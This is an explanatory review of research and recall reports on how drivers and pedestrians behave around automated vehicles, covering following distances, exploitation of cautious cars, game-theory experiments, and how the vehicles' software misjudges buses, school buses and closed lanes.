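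Drivers in one experiment accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of an approaching Prius when it looked automated. In each run, the participant was parked beside the road as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Partway through, half of the participants read a note saying that the car drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. Their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The others read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. The two groups were small and poorly matched from the start, so the effect of the reassuring note is uncertain.

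Participants then followed the Prius and overtook it. Those who had read the reassuring note moved back into the lane about 1.3 seconds ahead of it, compared with 1.7 seconds when participants had no information about the automated car. Their following distance, and their sideways distance and relative speed while overtaking, did not differ significantly between the automated and human-driven conditions.

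The men left less room in front of the Prius, where its driver or software would have had to handle any misjudgement, but not behind or beside it, where they controlled the distance. Soni and colleagues suggest that people expect an automated car to take more responsibility for keeping a safe distance. The cut-in result fits this explanation, except for the shortage of very tight gaps.

But participants lowered a hand instead of actually pulling out, and some said they felt safe because there was still a person in the Prius. The satellite positioning was also accurate only to about 4 m, which a car travels in about a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so the researchers could easily have missed a change in following distance as small as those reported elsewhere.

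### Why people may follow automated cars more closely

Several teams have found that people keep a shorter time headway behind automated cars. In one analysis of Waymo recordings, by Wen, Cui and Jian, drivers averaged 2.23 seconds behind the automated car and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven ones, as Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah report in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (2026). The obvious explanation is that people trust automated cars to drive safely. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, tested three others on recordings from Lyft's automated cars:

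- The recordings may catch people in different situations behind the two kinds of car. Headway varies with speed and with whether traffic is cruising or slowing down, so an uneven mix could produce a difference by itself.
- Automated cars may vary their driving less than human drivers do.
- Automated cars may have a different driving style, for instance in how they speed up and slow down.

By subdividing the data and running simulations, they found that all three contributed to the shorter headways. They emphasise consistent, stable driving, because a steady car is easier to follow closely.

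Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a driver wants to stay at least 20 m behind the car in front and takes 1.5 seconds to respond when it slows. If that car sometimes slows by 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3 m before the driver responds, so they need to start with 23 m. If it slows by only 0.5 m/s, 20.75 m is enough. At 15 m/s, the 2.25 m difference is 0.15 seconds of headway, the same as in the Waymo recordings. The driver has the same attitude to risk in both cases and may not know that the car in front is automated.

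Field tests suggest that drivers respond both to how steadily the car ahead moves and to what they believe about automation. Mahdinia and colleagues studied drivers following a car that reproduced either an automated or a human pattern of speeds. The drivers could not tell which pattern it was, but according to Reddy and colleagues, their own speed was about 19% less volatile behind the automated one. Zhao and colleagues tested ten drivers in China. When the drivers could recognise an automated car, those who trusted the technology followed more closely and sceptics left a larger gap. The difference disappeared when the car was not recognisable. The average change across such a group could be close to zero even if nearly everyone had adapted. In the Dutch test, half the men kept longer headways behind the "automated" Prius and half kept shorter ones, although the measurements were so imprecise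 that this could be chance.

Reddy and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 47 drivers to separate the effects of a car's appearance from those of its driving style. The lead car looked either automated or ordinary. Earlier in each drive, participants had met traffic that drove either in an automated style, with strict speeds and constant headways, or more like people. When participants followed the lead car, it used the same speed patterns regardless of its appearance or the earlier traffic. The experiment therefore tested the effects of appearance and learned expectations, and couldn't show whether a steadier lead car is easier to follow.

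Making a car look automated reduced the estimated gap at a standstill by about 1.5 m. This result is tentative because the researchers tested dozens of possible effects and this one only just reached statistical significance. They also report shorter safe headways in their summary, but neither appearance nor driving style significantly affected headway in their regressions.

### A change in whom people follow

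People leave different distances behind different kinds of vehicle, so a new mix of traffic can change the average headway on a road even if every driver behaves as before.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this with 63 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator (*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, 2026). Each drove along a motorway where automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the vehicles the simulator generated. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the share of automated trucks was 20%, but only 18.1% when it was 80%. At first sight, they seem to have become more cautious.

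In fact, they were mostly following different vehicles. The share of following time that drivers spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%, and they were much less likely to follow trucks closely than cars. In drives that included both, they spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at these short gaps but only 13.2% of their time behind trucks. Once the researchers accounted for time spent behind trucks, they found no remaining effect of the truck share.

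Chen and colleagues conclude that the change in traffic mix explains the whole effect, which is probably too strong. If the rate of close following had stayed at 28.3% behind cars and 13.2% behind trucks, the new mix would have reduced the overall rate by about 6 percentage points, not the observed 10. The rest comes from small drops in close following behind both cars (29.4% to 24.6%) and trucks (16.0% to 11.7%). Neither drop was statistically significant, but that doesn't show they were zero.

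The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of automation itself, because all the trucks were automated and all were 15 m long. Drivers may have kept back because the trucks were big. Earlier researchers found that drivers on real roads follow trucks *more* closely than cars, so the direction of the effect may be peculiar to the simulator. The simulator's close calls were certainly not realistic. Drivers had 113 rear-end conflicts (a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less), and the simulator registered contact in 44% of them. That is about one contact every 57 km, whereas even the highest of Goodall's estimated rates for human drivers works out at one every 80,000 km.

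De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij found that drivers in their simulator shortened their median headway from 2.09 to 1.35 seconds as the share of automated cars rose from zero to 100%, according to Reddy and colleagues. Participants couldn't tell which cars were automated, but those cars kept shorter headways and held their speed more strictly. The drivers may have copied the traffic around them, or they may just have been behind steadier cars more often. If they were copying, their habits had changed and might affect how they follow human drivers too, but if they were only responding to steadier cars, they would go back to longer headways behind an ordinary car.

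### Hesitation at stop signs

Junctions are harder to study than queues of traffic, because drivers approach from different directions and have to settle who goes first. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, examined about 2,600 encounters at all-way stop junctions in recordings from Waymo and Lyft. They measured how many seconds passed between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths met and the second one reaching it. They also calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before that point:

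*braking needed = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)*

A car 20 m away at 6 m/s, for example, needs to brake at 0.9 m/s². The researchers took the highest value during each approach. The table gives the averages of these values for human drivers who went second.

| Encounter | Braking needed after a human driver (m/s²) | Braking needed after an automated car (m/s²) | Time between vehicles after a human driver (s) | Time between vehicles after an automated car (s) |
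|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo data, paths cross | 0.53 | 0.69 | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| Waymo data, paths merge | 0.58 | 0.89 | 3.97 | 3.43 |
| Lyft data, paths cross | 0.61 | 0.88 | 4.68 | 3.85 |
| Lyft data, paths merge | 0.59 | 0.85 | 4.62 | 3.33 |

In all four comparisons, people reached the meeting point sooner after an automated car and needed to brake harder on the way, although the time differences in the Waymo data could be partly chance. Rahmani and colleagues think drivers slowed down late because they were unsure whether the automated car was yielding or going. This fits Barry Brown's account of hesitant self-driving cars at four-way stops. But position data can't show what drivers were thinking, and someone confident that the automated car would clear the junction in time could also arrive sooner and brake later.

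If caution is what surprises people, the effect should be larger with more cautious cars. Lyft's cars were more cautious than Waymo's. When they went second, they reached the crossing point more than 7 seconds after the human driver had left it, compared with about 5 seconds for Waymo's. Where paths crossed, an automated car in front increased the braking needed by more in the Lyft data (0.27 m/s²) than in the Waymo data (0.16 m/s²). Where paths merged, the increase was slightly smaller in the Lyft data (0.26 against 0.31 m/s²). These figures give only mixed support to the idea that caution is the problem.

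The extra braking is also slight. Every average is below 1 m/s², compared with about 7 m/s² for hard braking. Averages can hide rare emergencies, which would be hard to find in these data because the researchers filtered out rapid speed changes to remove noise. For Waymo at least, any confusion has led to few serious collisions at junctions, where its injury crash rate is far below that of human drivers.

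### How large the change is, and whether it causes crashes

Most of the changes in distance are less than half a car length. The 0.15-second difference in headway behind Waymo cars is about 2 m at 50 km/h, the cut-in difference at similar speeds is 1.7 m, and the standstill difference in the simulator is about 1.5 m. The 1.2-second fall in the Dutch test is much larger, about 14 m at 40 km/h, but participants had first read a reassuring note, and nobody had to drive into the gap.

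Differences between drivers are much larger. Chen and colleagues estimated the headway each driver settled at in close following, which ranged from 1.0 seconds near the bottom of the group to 2.4 seconds near the top. A shift of 0.15 seconds is about a tenth of that range, so whether a driver is cautious or impatient probably matters far more than whether the car ahead is automated.

A small reduction in headway could still matter to someone who already follows too closely. A driver whose headway only just equals their reaction time would, after moving any closer, hit the car ahead if it braked fully.

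None of this research shows that such collisions happen more often on real roads, and the crash records don't suggest that other drivers rear-end driverless Waymos more often than they rear-end human-driven cars. It may be reasonable to follow a steady car more closely, because the driver behind has fewer small changes of speed to react to.

An automated car that normally drives steadily would be dangerous if it stopped without warning, because the drivers behind it would have learned to leave less room. This might help explain why other drivers hit California's stationary test cars so often before 2020, but the crash reports didn't record how closely those drivers had been following.

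## Do people take advantage of machines that always give way?

Some people do, at least when they have little to lose. In money games, American players took advantage of a cooperative machine more often than of a cooperative person, and in driving experiments some people pushed in on cautious automated cars. There is much less evidence from real streets. Drivers leave slightly smaller gaps when they cut in ahead of Waymo cars, but there are other possible explanations for that.

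### When stepping out becomes the best choice

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) is an influential source of the idea that pedestrians will learn to exploit automated cars. It compares a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing to players in a milder version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each would rather go first, but the worst outcome is for both to go.

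On most streets, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way. Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians have far more to lose in a collision and that the driver might be drunk or distracted. If everyone knows that an automated car will stop, pedestrians can step out without risk instead of waiting. Millard-Ball expects pedestrians in dense cities to cross wherever they like while automated cars move slowly.

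Pedestrians can rely on a car to yield only if it has room to brake. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop, so always yielding doesn't protect anyone who steps out closer than that. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are automated, an assumption that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from Millard-Ball's paper.

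A worked example shows how much depends on that second condition. Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at once and unharmed at 0, waiting at −1 and a collision at −1,000. Then

*expected cost of stepping out = 1,000 × (1 − probability that the car yields)*

and stepping out beats waiting only if the car yields with a probability above 0.999. If automated cars yield 99.99% of the time, stepping out in front of one has an expected cost of 0.1, which is less than the cost of waiting. If human drivers yield 95% of the time, the cost is 50, and the pedestrian should wait.

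Suppose the pedestrian believes with probability *q* that the approaching car is automated. The chance of a collision is then 0.0001*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which is below 0.001 only when *q* is above about 0.982.

The main danger is then that a pedestrian mistakes a human-driven car for an automated one. Stepping out in front of an automated car saves 0.9 compared with waiting, but stepping out in front of a human driver loses 49, so one mistake cancels the gains from about 54 correct guesses. For a pedestrian who is exactly 98.2% sure that a car is automated, nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the few cars that turn out to have human drivers.

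It is difficult for pedestrians to be 98.2% sure that a car is automated while automated cars are rare. Suppose one car in 50 is automated and pedestrians identify them by a sensor on the roof. If 1% of human-driven cars carry something that looks similar, only about 67% of the cars that seem to have a sensor are automated. To reach 98.2%, no more than about one human-driven car in 2,700 could have a lookalike. Tesla's Model Y taxis don't have a roof sensor to identify them. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which the inconsistency between automated and human-driven cars could increase crashes during the transition, even if people would eventually adapt to a fully automated fleet.

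The example also shows a weakness in the prediction. It treats a collision as 1,000 times as bad as a wait. If a wait lasts ten seconds, that makes a collision about as bad as losing three hours, which is far too low for a serious injury. At a more realistic −1,000,000, the expected loss from stepping out in front of the automated car is 100, so the pedestrian should wait for it too. Pedestrians who weighed the risk properly would therefore step out only if they believed that failures were extremely rare. But they can also reduce the risk by putting a foot in the road while the car is still far away and watching whether it slows. Millard-Ball thinks this may be all they need to do.

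### Exploitation and justified confidence

Pedestrians exploit an automated car when they go first even though the car has the right of way, because they expect it to yield. A pedestrian who has the right of way at a marked crossing is not exploiting the car. If more people walk out at such crossings as automated cars spread, some of what looks like bullying will be pedestrians using the right of way they already had by law.

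Whether the pedestrian is safe depends instead on whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that they rely on the machine only as far as its competence in the situation allows. Someone who steps out mid-block in daylight, 60 m ahead of an automated car, may be exploiting it and still be right that it will stop. Someone with the right of way who emerges from behind a van 10 m ahead isn't exploiting the car, but at 50 km/h it can't stop in time. Exploitation mainly delays the passengers, while misplaced confidence gets people hurt. An experiment in which people take advantage of a machine therefore doesn't by itself show that they have misjudged it.

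### Games for money

The best-known experiments are the nine reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which involved nearly 2,000 people in total. Each person played a single game for money, knowing whether the other player was an anonymous human or an AI agent. The agent copied the choices of human players, so it cooperated about as often as people do rather than every time.

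In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who either shares, so that each gets 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents. Three-quarters of second players shared with a trusting human, but a third shared with a trusting AI agent. They had expected the AI agent to be at least as cooperative as a human, with 83% predicting that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human.

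The table shows the share of players who cooperated in each game. It includes results from a follow-up in Japan, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025).

| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player) | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
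| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last choice) | United States | 43% | 22% |

The Stag Hunt game tests whether people simply like to beat machines, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating. Americans cooperated with the machine almost as much as with a human, so most of them seem to have cared more about the money than about beating the machine. In the Reciprocity game, one player takes a risk purely to be kind, and then the other makes the last choice. People who took everything at that point felt significantly less guilty if the other player was a machine.

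Chicken is the closest of these games to a road crossing, but the stakes are much lower. Players who both give way get 70 points each. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other 100, and if neither does, both get nothing. A purely selfish player should push ahead whenever the other gives way more than 40% of the time, whereas the pedestrian in the worked example needed 99.9%. The result shows that people will take advantage of a machine when a "crash" costs them a dollar or so. It is also one of the less robust findings. When Karpus and colleagues described the agent differently in later experiments, people still exploited it in the Trust game but did so less in Chicken, although the researchers think general caution during the pandemic contributed to the drop.

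The differences between human and machine partners were much smaller in Japan than in the United States. After exploiting a machine, Japanese players rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Americans at 0.7. Karpus and colleagues conclude that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan, but their data support a smaller effect more strongly than no effect. Across both games, among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with a machine and 69% with a human. That gap could be due to chance, or it could be a smaller version of the American effect.

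People may also need time to learn that a machine is easy to exploit. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found no difference in how much people cooperated with human and artificial partners when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. When they played it repeatedly, they cooperated less with the artificial agent, even though it was acting on behalf of a human. Repeated play is closer to the situation of a pedestrian who meets the same company's taxis every day, and the result suggests that people would take advantage of a taxi even with a passenger inside.

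Other experiments found much more cooperation. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that promised to cooperate and kept its promise, whether it was a human or an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) also found high cooperation in repeated games with a chatbot. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* compared several kinds of AI agent over ten rounds, with a new partner each time. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but less often with agents that were selfish or that always cooperated. Low cooperation may therefore have more to do with a machine never pushing back than with its being a machine. In all three experiments, though, the players could exchange messages, which a pedestrian and an approaching car don't do.

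### Drivers who meet cautious cars

In a driving-simulator study, *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, Zhang, Wu and Mubbala (2025) found that people were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars, and that aggressive drivers cooperated less. When the vehicles were travelling in parallel, people gave way more to aggressive automated cars, but did so more riskily, with shorter times to collision and harder sideways movements.

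Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, studied which drivers take advantage of automated cars. They showed simulator videos to 36 people, whom a questionnaire had classed as aggressive, moderate or defensive drivers, with 12 in each group. In four scenes, the video paused before it was clear what the other car would do, and the participant chose, for example, whether to turn left in front of it or wait. For aggressive drivers, the odds of making the pushy choice were 2.6 times as high when the other car was automated. The difference was not significant for moderate drivers, defensive drivers or the group as a whole.

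This result is suggestive at best, because the aggressive drivers made only 48 choices about each kind of car and the test of whether the effect depended on driving style was not significant either. Ma and Zhang also mention a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues, who told people that automated cars drive defensively. People merged into smaller gaps in front of those cars when they were under time pressure, but the difference was not significant without time pressure.

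Some aggressive behaviour around automated cars may simply come from irritation. In another six scenes, Ma and Zhang's participants followed a car that made more cautious decisions when it was automated. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious and less comfortable behind the automated car than behind a human-driven one, and they more often wanted to overtake, change lanes or honk. A human driver who slowed down just as often might have annoyed them as much.

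People also have to believe that a car will stop before they can exploit it, and many don't trust automated cars that far. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, surveyed 417 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Wuhan, where driverless taxis operate commercially. About 80% would feel safer with a human driver handling an emergency than with the automated system. Observers who rode in the taxis for two weeks recorded 367 emergency brakings, some for pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles that rushed in. They didn't count how often human-driven taxis braked on the same streets, so we can't tell from this figure whether people got in the way of the automated ones more. The family in Barry Brown's footage waved on a car that had slowed for them.

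### Driving more assertively

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the WSJ that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that passive cars disrupt traffic. This can happen without anyone exploiting them. One change, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), is that the cars start to roll when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the crossing, as most human drivers do, although it is technically against the rules.

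A car that does this still yields, but for less time. It saves a few seconds at each crossing but leaves less margin for a pedestrian who drops something and turns back. One man in the WSJ article had just passed the front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate, and was "taken off guard".

An update can also endanger pedestrians who still expect the old behaviour. In the worked example, an update that lowers the chance of the car yielding from 99.99% to 99.8% raises the expected loss of stepping out from 0.1 to 2, so waiting becomes the better choice. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls between Waymo cars and pedestrians and cyclists, but this doesn't show that assertive driving caused them.

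### Occasionally refusing to yield

A more radical remedy is for the car sometimes not to give way. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled a car and a pedestrian who can judge each other's intentions only from position. They found that the best strategy for both must include some chance of allowing a collision. If the car poses no credible threat, the pedestrian can take priority every time and the car makes little or no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

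In the model, the two move in short steps toward the point where their paths cross. At each step, both choose simultaneously whether to go fast or slow. Slowing loses time, but if neither slows, they arrive together. Each side's best strategy is to become more likely to slow as the distance shrinks, without ever being certain to. Once one slows and the other doesn't, that settles who crosses first.

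With the payoffs in the worked example, cars would only have to fail to yield slightly more than one time in a thousand to make waiting the better choice for pedestrians. But if a million people stepped out anyway, the cars would hit about a thousand of them. Small children and others who had never heard of the threat would be among the most likely to step out. If the cars always braked at the last moment instead, the threat would stop working once people noticed.

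A milder penalty is to pass uncomfortably close. If people dislike that five times as much as waiting, the car would have to do it at least one time in five to deter them. Near misses would then be part of its normal driving, with little room for error if someone stumbled.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of this strategy with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed the path of a small one-passenger vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the walkers had to put a foot on every floor tile, and a passenger could cut the power at any time. As the model predicts, people became more likely to give way as they got closer. But in the best fit, the penalty for a collision was equal to only three seconds of delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds in real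 traffic. They suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle.

The passenger made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved all said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This is a small but direct example of people exploiting a guaranteed stop. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much the threat reduced exploitation. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but that figure can't show this either, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close.

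### Changing the street instead

Cities could also restrict pedestrians. Millard-Ball lists removing crossings, putting up fences along the pavement and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. These measures would keep traffic moving, but they would penalise people who rightly trusted the cars as well as those who misjudged them. Fences may also make the remaining encounters more dangerous, because anyone who climbs over one is likely to meet faster traffic.

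Millard-Ball's alternative is to give pedestrians the busiest streets and move drop-offs to the edges of commercial districts. This would remove many encounters, but passengers would have to walk the last stretch, including those who took a taxi because they can't walk far.

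## How do automated vehicles misjudge people?

An automated vehicle's software can be wrong about what another road user is, where they are going or whether they will give way. Recall reports, in which US developers must explain a safety defect to NHTSA, are some of the best evidence on these errors because outsiders often have no more direct way to learn what the software was predicting. The explanations deserve some caution because the companies write them. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false report about a 2023 crash.

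### From sensor readings to a decision

Most systems reach a decision in four steps and repeat them several times a second:

1. Detect. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect readings, and the software groups them into objects with a position, size and speed.
2. Classify. The software labels each object as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a bus and so on. The label affects which movements it expects, since a cyclist can swerve around a pothole much faster than a bus can.
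3. Predict. The software forecasts several possible futures for each road user and gives each a probability. In a public competition based on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, entrants see about one second of movement and predict the next eight, with up to six alternatives.
4. Plan. The software compares possible paths for the car against those futures and picks the one with the best balance of safety, legality, progress and comfort.

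Some newer systems use a single neural network to do most of this, which makes the steps harder to inspect. The car's path still depends on some estimate of what others will do.

An error at any step carries through to the next. Suppose a planner counts hitting a pedestrian as 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, so it slows whenever the predicted chance of a collision is above 0.1%. If the predicted chance is 0.05% but the real chance is 5%, the car keeps its speed even though the planner is working as designed.

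Most wrong predictions do no harm because the next sensor readings correct them. The dangerous ones last until the car no longer has room to brake. Bloomfield and colleagues consider intent particularly hard to predict, such as whether a parked car is about to pull out.

### Expecting others to follow the usual pattern

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars, a Lexus, hit a bus in Mountain View, California. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Lexus was preparing to turn right from a wide lane when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. It moved left within the lane at 2 mph to get past them, and its front fender struck the side of the bus, which was going straight at 15 mph.

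Google said afterwards that the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver expected the same and didn't take over. Google then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than cars. The original prediction may have been fine for most traffic, but it was wrong for a vehicle whose driver is less willing or able to stop for a car edging out.

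On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise car's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into its path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car instead went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

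The other car's lane was good evidence that it would turn, but its speed was evidence that it wouldn't. Tyres that can provide 8 m/s² of sideways grip limit a car to about 20 mph on a corner with a radius of 10 m, so the driver would have had to halve their speed first. Braking in the middle of the junction made sense if the other car was going to turn, but left the Cruise in its way if it wasn't.

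Cruise suspended these left turns and reduced its service area. A month later, it installed software that it said would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The police considered the other driver most at fault. Cruise pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, but a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could plausibly have been as high as one in 22,000.

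### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, even though its sensors had detected the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives Cruise's explanation. The bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and the sensors picked up both its front and rear sections until the rear section blocked the view of the front. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the hidden front section was moving forward and would pull the rear along with it, so the car braked too late.

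Software needs to keep track of things it can't currently detect, such as a child who has just walked behind a van. In this crash, Cruise's software gave more weight to a guess about the hidden half of the bus than to readings from the visible half. Cruise traced the fault to a January software release and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

Waymo's towed-truck recall also involved two connected vehicles. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo approaching from behind hit the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may wrongly predict how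 a towed vehicle will move if it doesn't follow straight behind the one towing it.

Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. As the second collision shows, cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas if one human driver misreads an odd-looking load, the next will probably read it correctly. A rare scene can therefore cause several crashes if it lasts long enough for more than one of these cars to encounter it.

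### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

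The cause was a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting others' intentions. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new method sometimes led the software to determine that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, or another priority vehicle, and should move on. The software had detected the bus correctly, but it misjudged the driver's intention and then prioritized making way over staying put.

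Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. By 17 November 2025 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that making way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus.

A year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

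At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

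This case shows that asking a human can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. It doesn't show that Waymo's update failed, because the car did stop and wait. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that regulators should know what remote helpers can authorise, how companies record those decisions, and how quickly they can withdraw a helper's authority if something goes wrong.

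### Driving into closed lanes

When a road crew closes a freeway lane, the workers rely on drivers to stay out of it. Software that treats the lane as open is also likely to predict moving vehicles there, rather than people on foot with their backs to the traffic.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. If avoiding another hazard takes priority, a car may detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

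Waymo paused freeway driving and changed the software to recognise these zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

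California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the recent incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

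Two days before the ban, three more Waymos drove into lanes closed off with cones, after a 6 November update that was meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. Waymo filed a separate recall for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had already fixed by then.

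Waymo's low average crash rate is a poor measure of the risk to a road worker. There were few incidents in October and early November for a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, but they are worrying because they continued after two rounds of fixes and because several cars often made the same error on the same day.

### Stopping when the way ahead is uncertain

Automated cars can also cause trouble by stopping when their software is too uncertain to proceed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the road, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

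Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm its assessment of the situation. So many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited a long time for a response.

Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If cars send 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 50 a minute, and after 20 minutes a car that asks for help must wait 10 minutes for an answer. Each request may be reasonable on its own, but staff can keep up only if the requests are spread out over time. Waymo addressed this by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less confirmation.

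A car can also get stuck because its planner cannot find a path that it predicts will be safe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In Fox and colleagues' model, pedestrians take advantage of the car, but Trautman and Krause showed that a robot can freeze even when nobody is trying to take advantage of it.

Suppose two people, each 0.5 m wide, are walking towards a robot along a corridor 6 m wide. The robot predicts their paths separately, as if neither would react to it. The further ahead it looks, the less certain their positions are. If the area each person might occupy widens by 0.5 m on either side every second, it is 3.5 m wide after 3 seconds. Two such areas can fill the corridor, so every path ahead appears to risk a collision and the robot stops. But the two people would probably have moved aside a little.

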